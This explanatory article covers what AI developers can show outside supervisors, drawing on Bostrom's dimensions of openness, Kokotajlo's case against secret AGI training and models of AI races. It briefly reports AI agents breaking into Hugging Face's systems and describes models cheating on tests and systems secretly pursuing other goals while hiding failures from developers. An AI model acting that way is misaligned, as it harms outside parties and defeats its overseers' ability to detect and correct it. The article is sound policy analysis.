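# Partial openness to outside supervisors: what outsiders can usefully inspect of an AI project's plans, goals and safety work

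## What is partial openness to outside supervisors?

Partial openness to outside supervisors means that an AI developer shows some of its work to people it does not control and withholds the rest. It typically shows its safety methods, plans and goals, but not its code, algorithms or trained model. An outside supervisor may be a research group that tests models, an auditor, a government institute, a regulator or a state attorney general.

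Rivals could use a leading AI company's secrets to catch up, and criminals or hostile states could use them to do harm, so publishing everything looks reckless. But people outside the company carry much of the risk of what it builds, and under full secrecy they can only rely on what the company tells them. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data sets. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the disclosure set off a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In each case, the victim was outside the company whose precautions had failed.

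### Bostrom's dimensions of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, analyzed partial openness in a technical report, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2016), which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning a list of separate settings, each a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish all its code and say nothing about its plans, or do the reverse. The most open arrangement Bostrom imagined, which no large developer of the time came close to, had cameras and microphones running permanently in the laboratory so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings.

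He judged openness over the long term by its effect on two problems that AI at or above the general human level would raise. The control problem is how to design such systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that hold such systems to use them for the common good. A project could solve the control problem and still leave the system in the hands of a small group that serves only itself.

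| What the developer opens | Bostrom's verdict | His reason | His qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms, source code | Good in the near term, dangerous near the end | Techniques spread faster, but rivals draw level and the leader can no longer afford to pause | Early openness costs less, since early results would spread anyway |
| Data | Much the same as science and code | The same considerations apply | Privacy can stand in the way, and many data sets serve only one application |
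| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders add labour and independent views | Only if it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare and keep watch | In some models the knowledge makes a race worse |
| Plans | Favourable, with no separate heading | Outsiders gain foresight without technical detail | Plans overlap with expected progress, where the verdict is mixed |
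| Values, goals, governance structure | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals trust each other more | He names no particular cost |

These conclusions rest on argument, with very little data, and Bostrom calls them tentative. Openness about safety measures and about goals is plausibly positive whether one cares mainly about people now alive or gives future generations equal weight, which makes those two conclusions more robust than the others. The conclusion about openness of code and science depends on which view one takes, because faster progress benefits people now alive while a tighter race may endanger everyone who comes later.

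Openness can also change over time. A project could publish freely while dangerous systems are far off and stop later. Bostrom argued that this undermines one of the main reasons to favour open science, which is the hope that it stops a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. A policy that the developer can reverse at the critical moment does not commit it to sharing anything. He added in a note that if closing is harder than opening, a developer who starts open gives up an option that a more guarded one keeps.

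In one sentence of the journal's list of policy implications, Bostrom wrote that partial openness "appears desirable" where it lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise the organisation's plans and goals. Contributing means helping to find dangers and design remedies. He expected outsiders to be useful here partly because people fool themselves more easily about the safety of what they build than about its power. Supervising means watching what the organisation intends to do and whether it does it. Bostrom said little about who should supervise. He came closest in an endnote, where he proposed that a trusted, neutral third party monitor progress at several organisations, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps settle disputes.

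According to Bostrom, separate verdicts are useful only to the extent that a developer can open one dimension without revealing much about the others. Such spillover is hard to avoid with present-day systems. Much of what makes a model well behaved comes from the same stage of training, and often the same methods, that make it capable, so a full account of how it was made well behaved also reveals a good deal about how it was made capable.

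Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorted Bostrom's dimensions of openness into technical information (papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She agreed with him that strategic openness is probably beneficial. On the technical side, she argued that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. A developer might even publish the code that specifies a system's goal (the objective function) and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the goal without learning how the system achieves it.

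That proposal is hard to apply to current language models, because they contain no short piece of code that states their values. The nearest equivalent is a model specification, the developer's written account of the values and behaviour it tries to train into its models. An outsider can read this document but cannot tell from it whether the training worked. Krakovna also conceded that it is difficult to verify how much technical information a company is sharing, which is a reason to want someone inside the company.

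### The objects an outsider might ask to see

The remaining terms in this subject are easiest to learn in the order a developer meets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has standard definitions of most of them.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of connected nodes. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them repeatedly. The trained weights make up most of the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the system without paying to train it. This is why developers guard weights so closely. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An outsider with a series of checkpoints can look for the point at which a troubling behaviour first appeared, which the finished model alone doesn't show.

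Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. If a developer rewards a programming model for passing tests, the model may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to cheat on the tests. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misspecification, where the stated objective is a poor substitute for the intended one. Anyone who wants to know what a model has learned to pursue therefore has reason to ask what the developer rewarded.

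Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps can indicate how a model arrived at a result, including one it should not have been seeking. They are also commercially sensitive, because a rival that obtained enough good reasoning could use it for distillation, which is training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

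Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release and sometimes without one. Ordinary customers and outside academics have no access to these systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and some others thought the answer would vary by company, or that companies might sell a weaker version and keep the full one. But if those who expect companies to keep the models internal are right, a supervisor who examines only released products will miss the systems that matter most.

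The last two kinds of document on the list are safety frameworks and safety cases. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Most take the form of if-then commitments, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The company usually makes this argument on its own behalf.

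### Publishing to everyone and giving access to a few

When Bostrom wrote "openness" without qualification, he meant release into the public domain. Anyone can then read the material, including rivals and thieves, and nobody can take it back. But anyone can also check it, including critics the company would never have invited.

A developer can instead give access to a small number of people, whom it chooses and who accept its terms, and show them material that it would never publish. ITPro reported that OpenAI's November 2026 arrangement with four outside organisations listed model checkpoints, source code and training data among the things they might see. The public sees none of this material directly and has to trust both the visitors' competence and the terms of their access. An argument against publication therefore does not necessarily apply to this kind of access. Bostrom's worry that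 open science would tighten the race is about what competitors learn, and a tester bound to secrecy tells them nothing unless something leaks.

When he discussed capabilities, he noted that some actors might disclose selectively, to audiences they consider constructive. Technocrats would like that, since they fear that a wide public debate would be more heated than informative. Believers in direct democracy would object that the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. The same objection applies equally to any scheme in which a company chooses its own supervisors.

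Developers can also combine the two modes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that when Meta announced its Llama language model in February 2023, it shared the code and the training details but made researchers and officials apply for the weights. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek later released open-weight models, whose weights anyone could download, and Google and OpenAI released some alongside their closed products.

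AI developers have become much more secretive since 2016, when Bostrom wrote that most leading developers worked with a high degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu then regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. By 2025 Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The new rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. Such work is uncomfortably close to the category that Bostrom most wanted open. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

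Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They had changed both the indicators and the set of companies, which may explain part of the fall. Other signs of declining disclosure do not depend on how companies are scored. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

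Companies' secrecy only partly matches Bostrom's advice. They disclose least about training data and computing power, which he would let them keep secret at a late stage, but they disclose equally little about how people use their models and with what effect. They do tend to publish tests of capabilities and risks, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Partial openness would mean more disclosure for most leading companies today, though it would have meant less for a laboratory that published nearly everything.

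### Inspecting a model and inspecting an organisation

Llama and its successors also show that it matters what an outsider can inspect. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models, but Wan and colleagues gave the three companies an average score of only 30. An outsider can study such a model for as long as they like and still learn very little about how its maker chose the data, weighed the risks or decided on the release.

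Outsiders can inspect a model to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. They can also inspect the organisation to learn what its leaders intend, who can stop a launch, what the staff worry about and whether the company keeps to its own safety framework. Wan and colleagues justify measuring organisations by arguing that companies make the core decisions that shape the technology. Good results for the model are weak evidence about the organisation, and vice versa. A careful company can produce a model with a hidden flaw, and a company whose model passes every test today may plan to skip the tests next year.

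Bostrom's two problems divide in roughly the same way. The control problem is mostly about the system, and the political problem is about the people who hold it. The match is loose because control of the system may also depend on facts about the organisation, such as whether a company pauses when it finds a flaw.

Some material is evidence about both the model and the company. The results of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are evidence about the model, and the quality of those tests is evidence about the company. The 2026 pilots of embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the developer, covered both subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of how models behave during training, testing and internal deployment, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot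 with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests. Neither gives outsiders the view of the organisation that its employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system.

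## Why would outside scrutiny make AI development safer?

Secrecy stops outsiders from making an AI system either safer or more powerful. Bostrom pointed out that these effects seem at first to cancel out. If outsiders sped up work on safety and capability equally, letting them in would bring no gain in safety. Anyone arguing for outside scrutiny therefore has to show that outsiders help more with safety than with capability, or that they do some other good, such as warning the public or monitoring the people in charge.

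### Optimism about one's own safety work

Bostrom's first reason to expect outside scrutiny to improve safety more than capability is that developers may be biased. A developer constantly learns how capable its system is from test results and from whether customers keep paying. It learns much less about how safe the system is, because the worst accidents may be rare or still to come. If developers tend to be optimistic, and optimism lasts longest where facts seldom contradict it, they will misjudge safety more than capability. Outsiders who don't share that optimism would then correct developers' judgments about safety, where the errors are largest.

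AI developers plausibly get little feedback on safety. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI with rocketry. SpaceX's engineers can simulate a launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements. Their rockets still blow up, and the engineers correct the simulation and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a large neural network will acquire in training, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards. Kokotajlo adds that some failures would lead the system to stop its developers from noticing them, leaving the developers with no feedback at all.

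The weaker premise is that outsiders judge better than insiders. Bostrom suggested a parallel with the dispute over experiments that make dangerous viruses, such as bird flu, spread more easily. The insiders were influenza researchers, and the outsiders were epidemiologists, from a neighbouring field, who doubted that the work should continue.

*Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how far apart the two sides' estimates were. Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory per year. Fouchier, who did such experiments himself, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. If his figure also refers to a single laboratory, the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

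Gryphon Scientific later estimated the yearly risk from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, a figure cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Because that range covers the whole country, it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, but a far higher one than Fouchier did. Nobody knows the true rate, so the case can't prove that outsiders judge risk better. Still, Fouchier's estimate was a period more than twice the age of the universe, which looks a lot like the overconfidence Bostrom had in mind.

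Fouchier's reasoning also illustrates a common objection to outside review, that outsiders lack context. Accident records from ordinary laboratories may indeed be a poor guide to the risk at one with unusual precautions, but the way to settle that is to let someone inspect the precautions. Similarly, to correct an AI developer's optimism, outsiders need its test results, its risk estimates and a detailed account of the safeguards it relies on. They can do most of this without learning how the developer made the model capable.

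Outsiders may also bring their own values. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of the ethics of medical research, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits outweigh the risks and no safer method would bring the same benefits. An influenza researcher could accept all their estimates and still reject that standard. The bias argument is a reason to listen to outsiders about how large a risk is, but it gives them no special authority on how much risk is acceptable.

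Scrutiny can also slow the work. In January 2012, the influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. Unclear vocabulary is part of the trouble in this field. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021) complain in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* that scientists have never agreed on what "gain of function" means, which has made the benefits and risks harder to discuss. An AI developer could reasonably ask its reviewers to agree in advance on what they are looking for. It would have a weaker case for refusing any delay, since Bostrom's main worry about a close race is that no developer in it could risk pausing.

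### Safety as a public good

Bostrom's second reason is that outside researchers and their funders might devote a larger share of their effort to safety than developers do, so admitting them would raise the share of all AI work that goes to it. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. A developer pays for its own safety work while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, but it keeps much of the profit from a more capable model. Outsiders have less of a stake in that profit, so they have less reason to favor capability over safety.

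Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 10 of them working on safety, and admits 20 outsiders, 15 of them working on safety. The share of people working on safety rises from 10% to about 21%. Bostrom noted that the effect reverses for an exceptionally altruistic developer. If 80 of the 100 researchers already worked on safety, the same outsiders would lower the share slightly, to about 79%, though the number of people working on safety would still rise from 80 to 95. Admitting them would therefore do net harm only if the five outsiders working on capability did more harm, by bringing dangerous systems closer, than the 15 working on safety did good.

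He also warned that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are, so the exception is a convenient excuse for keeping outsiders away. A developer that wants to claim it should at least show outsiders how many people and how much computing power it gives to safety, so that they don't have to rely only on its opinion of itself.

Outsiders can have mixed motives too. Bostrom noted that volunteers may prefer to work on capability because it is more fun or a better way to show off their skill. Partial openness helps because a developer can admit people specifically for safety work and give them only the access that work requires. Some reviewers will still want a publication, a grant or confirmation of a danger they have long warned about. Developers and outsiders are entitled to ask about each other's interests.

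### Advance warning for governments and the public

Outsiders can be useful even if they do no safety work, because governments, companies and ordinary people can only prepare for a technology they know is coming. Its developer knows first. Kokotajlo guessed in the AI Futures Project essay that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and expected developers of the most advanced systems to try to keep those systems secret for longer.

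According to Bostrom, earlier knowledge would improve forecasts of the risk that developers lose control of their systems. Society could then invest more in solutions where they are most needed. For this, outsiders would need to know what present systems can do, what the developer expects next and how it plans to respond. Bostrom states that these benefits do not depend on detailed technical information.

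Knowing how far each project has got would also help a government decide when and where to step in, so Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely. Openness about science and code would tend to make it less likely, by spreading AI development among many groups and countries and leaving less for any one government to seize. He did not say whether nationalisation would be good or bad, since that depends partly on who would otherwise control advanced AI. On balance he thought it good for a wide range of actors to have more foresight, although rivals would also learn of a developer's progress.

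His judgment depends on that wide range. If a developer privately briefs one government, that government learns when to intervene, but everyone else is no better prepared and has no chance to object. The foresight argument therefore supports telling many people a moderate amount more strongly than it supports telling a few people everything.

### A small group without witnesses

Kokotajlo predicts something close to that private briefing. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument has four premises:

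1. A company that builds AGI will be able to keep it secret for some months. It will want to, because it fears a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.
2. Only a few dozen people will then check whether the system can be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
3. If this group trusts a system that is secretly pursuing other goals, the result could be a catastrophe.
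4. If the system really does what they want, the group will have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government.

He concludes that training AGI in secret would be unsafe in the one case and unethical in the other.

The first premise is a forecast, and Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy might fail if AGI had to learn from, say, millions of conversations with customers. He includes officials in the second premise because the company would have a motive to tell the president. If an employee exposed a project the president knew nothing about, the president might shut it down, but if he were already part of the project, he would regard the employee as a traitor. So a single well-informed outsider, even the most powerful one, may end up protecting the secret.

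The fourth premise can hold even if leaders aren't malicious. They might intend to hand power back, then worry about facing trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask their AI systems how to avoid it. Kokotajlo also lists less dramatic temptations, such as using AGI to win lawsuits, defeat critics in the press or work out which employees are leaking information.

He once opposed openness in AGI development, and gives three reasons for changing his mind. First, he used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now believes they will race nearly as hard as they can regardless. The Chinese government would probably find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. Second, his picture of openness was too simple. He had overlooked arrangements in which the public knows what the systems can do and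 scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights. Third, he had hoped to prevent abuse of power by ensuring that good people built AGI first, but now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

To guard against this danger, outsiders mostly need information about the organisation: what its unreleased models can do, who uses them and for what, and whom the models would obey if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish their best internal test scores once the models pass a certain level, and keep a public safety case up to date. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without permission. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but admits that it would also let bad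 actors learn some things sooner.

Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. Outside observers can restrain that group only if they can report what they see and someone else can act on it. A handful of evaluators bound to confidentiality would therefore do little about the danger he describes. They might do a great deal to correct the developer's optimism, because a few competent reviewers can do that by talking to the developer in private. The power argument therefore requires much wider openness than the bias argument does.

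### Kantrowitz on the costs of secrecy

An older argument is that secrecy gradually damages the organisations that practise it. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who had worked on missiles, wrote about military technology in peacetime. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, and argued that a democracy gains more from it than its adversaries do.

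Kantrowitz's reasoning starts from Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. People can correct ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important, but other errors are "cherished" because powerful people have prestige, money or political standing invested in them. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political battle that the more powerful side tends to win. Kantrowitz added that people who see others use secrecy to hide failure or gain advancement learn to do the same, so the corruption slowly spreads. A new organisation can therefore work well in secret for a short time, as the American scientific organisations of the Second World War did.

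One of Kantrowitz's few pieces of evidence came from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), objected to research published by a handful of mathematicians without access to the agency's secrets, because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency must expect other countries' best secret efforts to miss things that a small open programme would find, and asked whether the agency's own secret work might miss them too.

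The evidence for that inference is mixed. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before it appeared in the open literature. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without failing. Kantrowitz cited few sources, and warned readers that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. In Reason's profile of him, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, he said he still needed to study the history of secrecy to strengthen his case.

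Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends largely on whether the damage it does grows with time. An organisation with valuable secrets may reasonably accept roughly constant damage, but damage that keeps growing must eventually outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Agencies and defence contractors that had worked in secret for decades were not obviously worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, though larger budgets could have hidden a decline. There is better evidence that secrecy reduces public trust in an organisation. *Security Classification of Information* attributes much of the US Atomic Energy Commission's loss of credibility to unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout. Losing credibility is a real harm, but it doesn't show that the commission's technical work got worse.

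Kantrowitz also counted faster technical progress among the benefits of openness. People who fear that AI is moving too fast will not welcome that, but they can still accept his point about cherished errors. In an AI company, such an error might be a flawed safety test that the leadership is relying on to justify a launch. To challenge it, outsiders need the evidence and reasoning behind the decision, and ideally the objections that staff raised. An employee who lost the argument inside the company could then take it to those outsiders.

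In 1985 he organised a public cross-examination at Dartmouth College on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield. According to Reason magazine, the four scientists who took part, including Richard Garwin, a prominent critic of the plan, agreed on much of the technical substance and narrowed many of their disputes to specific questions. This was a small trial, and critics of the format objected that people often disagree about values even when they agree on the facts. But the trial suggests that partisan reviewers can still be useful if someone who disagrees with them can question them.

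Kantrowitz accepted that the design of a decoy warhead must remain secret, since an enemy who knew it could tell the decoy from the real thing. But he wanted people with no access to the secret programme to do separate, unclassified research into the underlying science. Bostrom might instead close the science at a late stage while keeping plans and goals open. Independent research of Kantrowitz's kind can uncover weaknesses that a secret AI project probably shares, without anyone entering the company. But it cannot reveal whether the company already knows about a weakness and has decided to launch anyway.

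## Does telling outsiders about an AI project make the race more dangerous?

What a developer shows to a supervisor may eventually reach its rivals, which could make AI development more dangerous in two ways. Rivals who obtain the developer's technology become stronger competitors, and even those who learn only how strong the developer is may respond by taking less care themselves. Bostrom's 2016 report concentrates on the first danger, and a mathematical model he published with two colleagues in 2013 deals with the second.

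### Shared technology and the option to pause

AI developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. Bostrom argued that if they all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they will differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when the most dangerous systems arrive.

He asked what would happen if making such a system controllable took six months of work that could not begin until the rest of the system was finished. A developer with a year's lead could do the work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to someone less careful. If many rivals are close behind, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises with precautions that make a system perform worse. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a wide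 lead could use it and stay ahead while looking for a better method.

The argument that openness makes the race more dangerous is a reason not to share things that help a rival build AI. It gives little reason to withhold a list of who can stop a launch. The argument is also weaker if rivals lack chips more than ideas, because shared code then does less to help them catch up.

A narrow lead is not always more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between great powers, the shared risk can fall when the side that is behind catches up, if the rivals are hostile enough. In *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the other side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. This bargain holds only for some sizes of lead.

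### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked whether information alone could make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winning team's system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's *s*.

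Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose at first that two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the cut gains it 0.01 × *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes the team's victories slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 1/(2*e*), capped at 1. At full enmity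 (*e* = 1), both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. At full enmity, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will do this whenever it would still have some chance of a safe victory. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.2, so that the follower has no room to go lower. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, again with a maximum of 1. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the average risk at full enmity is about 67%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can be twice as careful for the same gap, up to the maximum, and the average risk falls to about 42%.

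Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case where each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), so a strong team is careful and a weak team gambles, because gambling is its best hope of winning. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 1 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 |
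|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In the last column, skill varies twice as much, so skipping precautions matters less to the result.

The 2013 paper's abstract states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Bostrom later cited the model for the same point, adding that it holds even when the information doesn't help anyone design AI. But the table only partly supports this. Ignorance is safest in every column, but either of the last two rows can be the safer one, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, whereas when they are public, it is likely if the second team is close behind.

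The last two rows are the relevant comparison for AI companies today. Armstrong and colleagues defended the first row by noting that in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be, so developers were in effect ignorant of their own ability. A company that tests its models every week is no longer ignorant of its ability, and can only choose whether to tell its rivals too. In the model, telling them makes no difference to the risk in the first column, reduces it in the second and increases it in the third.

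The model supports Bostrom's warning about sharing code more firmly than any warning about sharing news about a project. If shared code halved the spread of capabilities, from a range of 1 to a range of 0.5, the risk at full enmity with public information would rise from 67% to 83%. Having five teams instead of two, with the original spread, would also raise it to 83%.

None of these percentages is a forecast, because each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to events. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a laboratory's leaders might invest far more in safety once they believed their own work was dangerous. That is a good reason to doubt the first row. When a team learns how capable its system is, it also learns how much damage the system could do, which the model leaves out.

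### Luck, time and the chance to respond

The 2013 model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it. In this version, a lead only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut corners. When luck matters a lot, a small advantage is hardly worth a risk, so the first effect outweighs the second and public information is safer than private.

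Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted an example with enmity at 0.9, in which public information became the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness passed 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a state ahead by 0.5 about 95%. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. It could become more decisive if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

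Their historical cases are suggestive, though picked to illustrate the model. The American government underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and gave its own programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then hurried and launched a satellite within four months. With long-range missiles, the problem was false information. Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they didn't have, and the US Air Force estimated that they would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

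Emery-Xu and colleagues take the missile case as evidence that rivals race dangerously when they cannot see each other's capabilities. The case is at least as good an argument for having someone check a rival's claims. But the race continued well after the United States knew it was ahead, and by 1965 the country had built more than 1,000 missiles.

A rival that learns it is behind may not give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which falling behind led to unsafe development. If people in real companies behave the same way, publishing a leader's progress could make the others more reckless even when the gap is wide.

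Time may be the most important thing that both models leave out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether two profit-seeking firms would do that without government intervention. In this model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability moves past it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, the firms can speed up or slow down at any moment in response to what they see.

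They also added a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. The firms race however short the delay if the risk is low, but can keep each other to a safe pace even with a long delay if the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, they can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a bigger lead the longer it goes unnoticed.

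In their formulas, with one set of mid-range values and a constant risk once capability passes safety, keeping to the agreed pace is worth 0.40 to a firm. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if the rival never notices. A firm will therefore keep to the pace unless it expects to hide its cheating for long enough. If Kokotajlo is right about how late the public hears of new capabilities, delays in discovery last for months in practice.

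This is a serious counterweight to the 2013 result. News about capability can frighten rivals into cutting corners, but it also lets them see that nobody is cheating, and without that assurance they have little reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh do not claim that transparency is enough. Even with a very short delay, both firms racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by slowing down alone.

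### Trust between rivals

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in all three versions of the 2013 model, or leaves it at zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, agreeing on common aims, merging projects and sharing discoveries to reduce it, and warned that secrecy can hinder trust. Bostrom thought openness about goals would help because a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it. He also recommended ways for companies to share in each other's success, such as owning each other's stock or starting joint research ventures.

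Suppose two teams at full enmity each know only their own capabilities, and the risk is 67%. If opening up reveals their capabilities but also halves their enmity, the risk falls to 42%. By this estimate, openness about goals could be worth revealing some information about capabilities.

However, Bostrom assumes the effect of openness on enmity, and his model contains nothing about goals. A company might announce goals that its rivals detest, which would increase enmity. It might also announce attractive goals it doesn't intend to keep, and experienced rivals will allow for that. Joint ownership is harder to fake, and so is a report from someone who has looked inside the company, if the rivals believe that person.

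### A neutral supervisor, and what leaks do to it

The trusted third party that Bostrom suggested seems to avoid the whole problem. It can correct the companies' optimism about their own safety work without telling anyone how capable each company's system is, so capabilities remain private in the sense used in the 2013 model.

But if a supervisor says nothing, rivals cannot hold each other to a pace, because they won't be told when one of them has broken it. The supervisor might therefore report only some facts, though choosing them is difficult. If it announced only that the leader was far ahead, in the hope of calming everyone down, rivals would infer from its silence at other times that the race was close. It would do better to report one thing on a fixed schedule, such as whether each company has stayed within limits that all of them accepted. Rivals would then learn what they need to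 keep an agreement, and fairly little about who is winning.

All the companies would have to regard such a supervisor as neutral. An evaluator that works for one developer, on that developer's terms, may be able to improve the developer's safety work, but competitors have no particular reason to believe the evaluator's reports.

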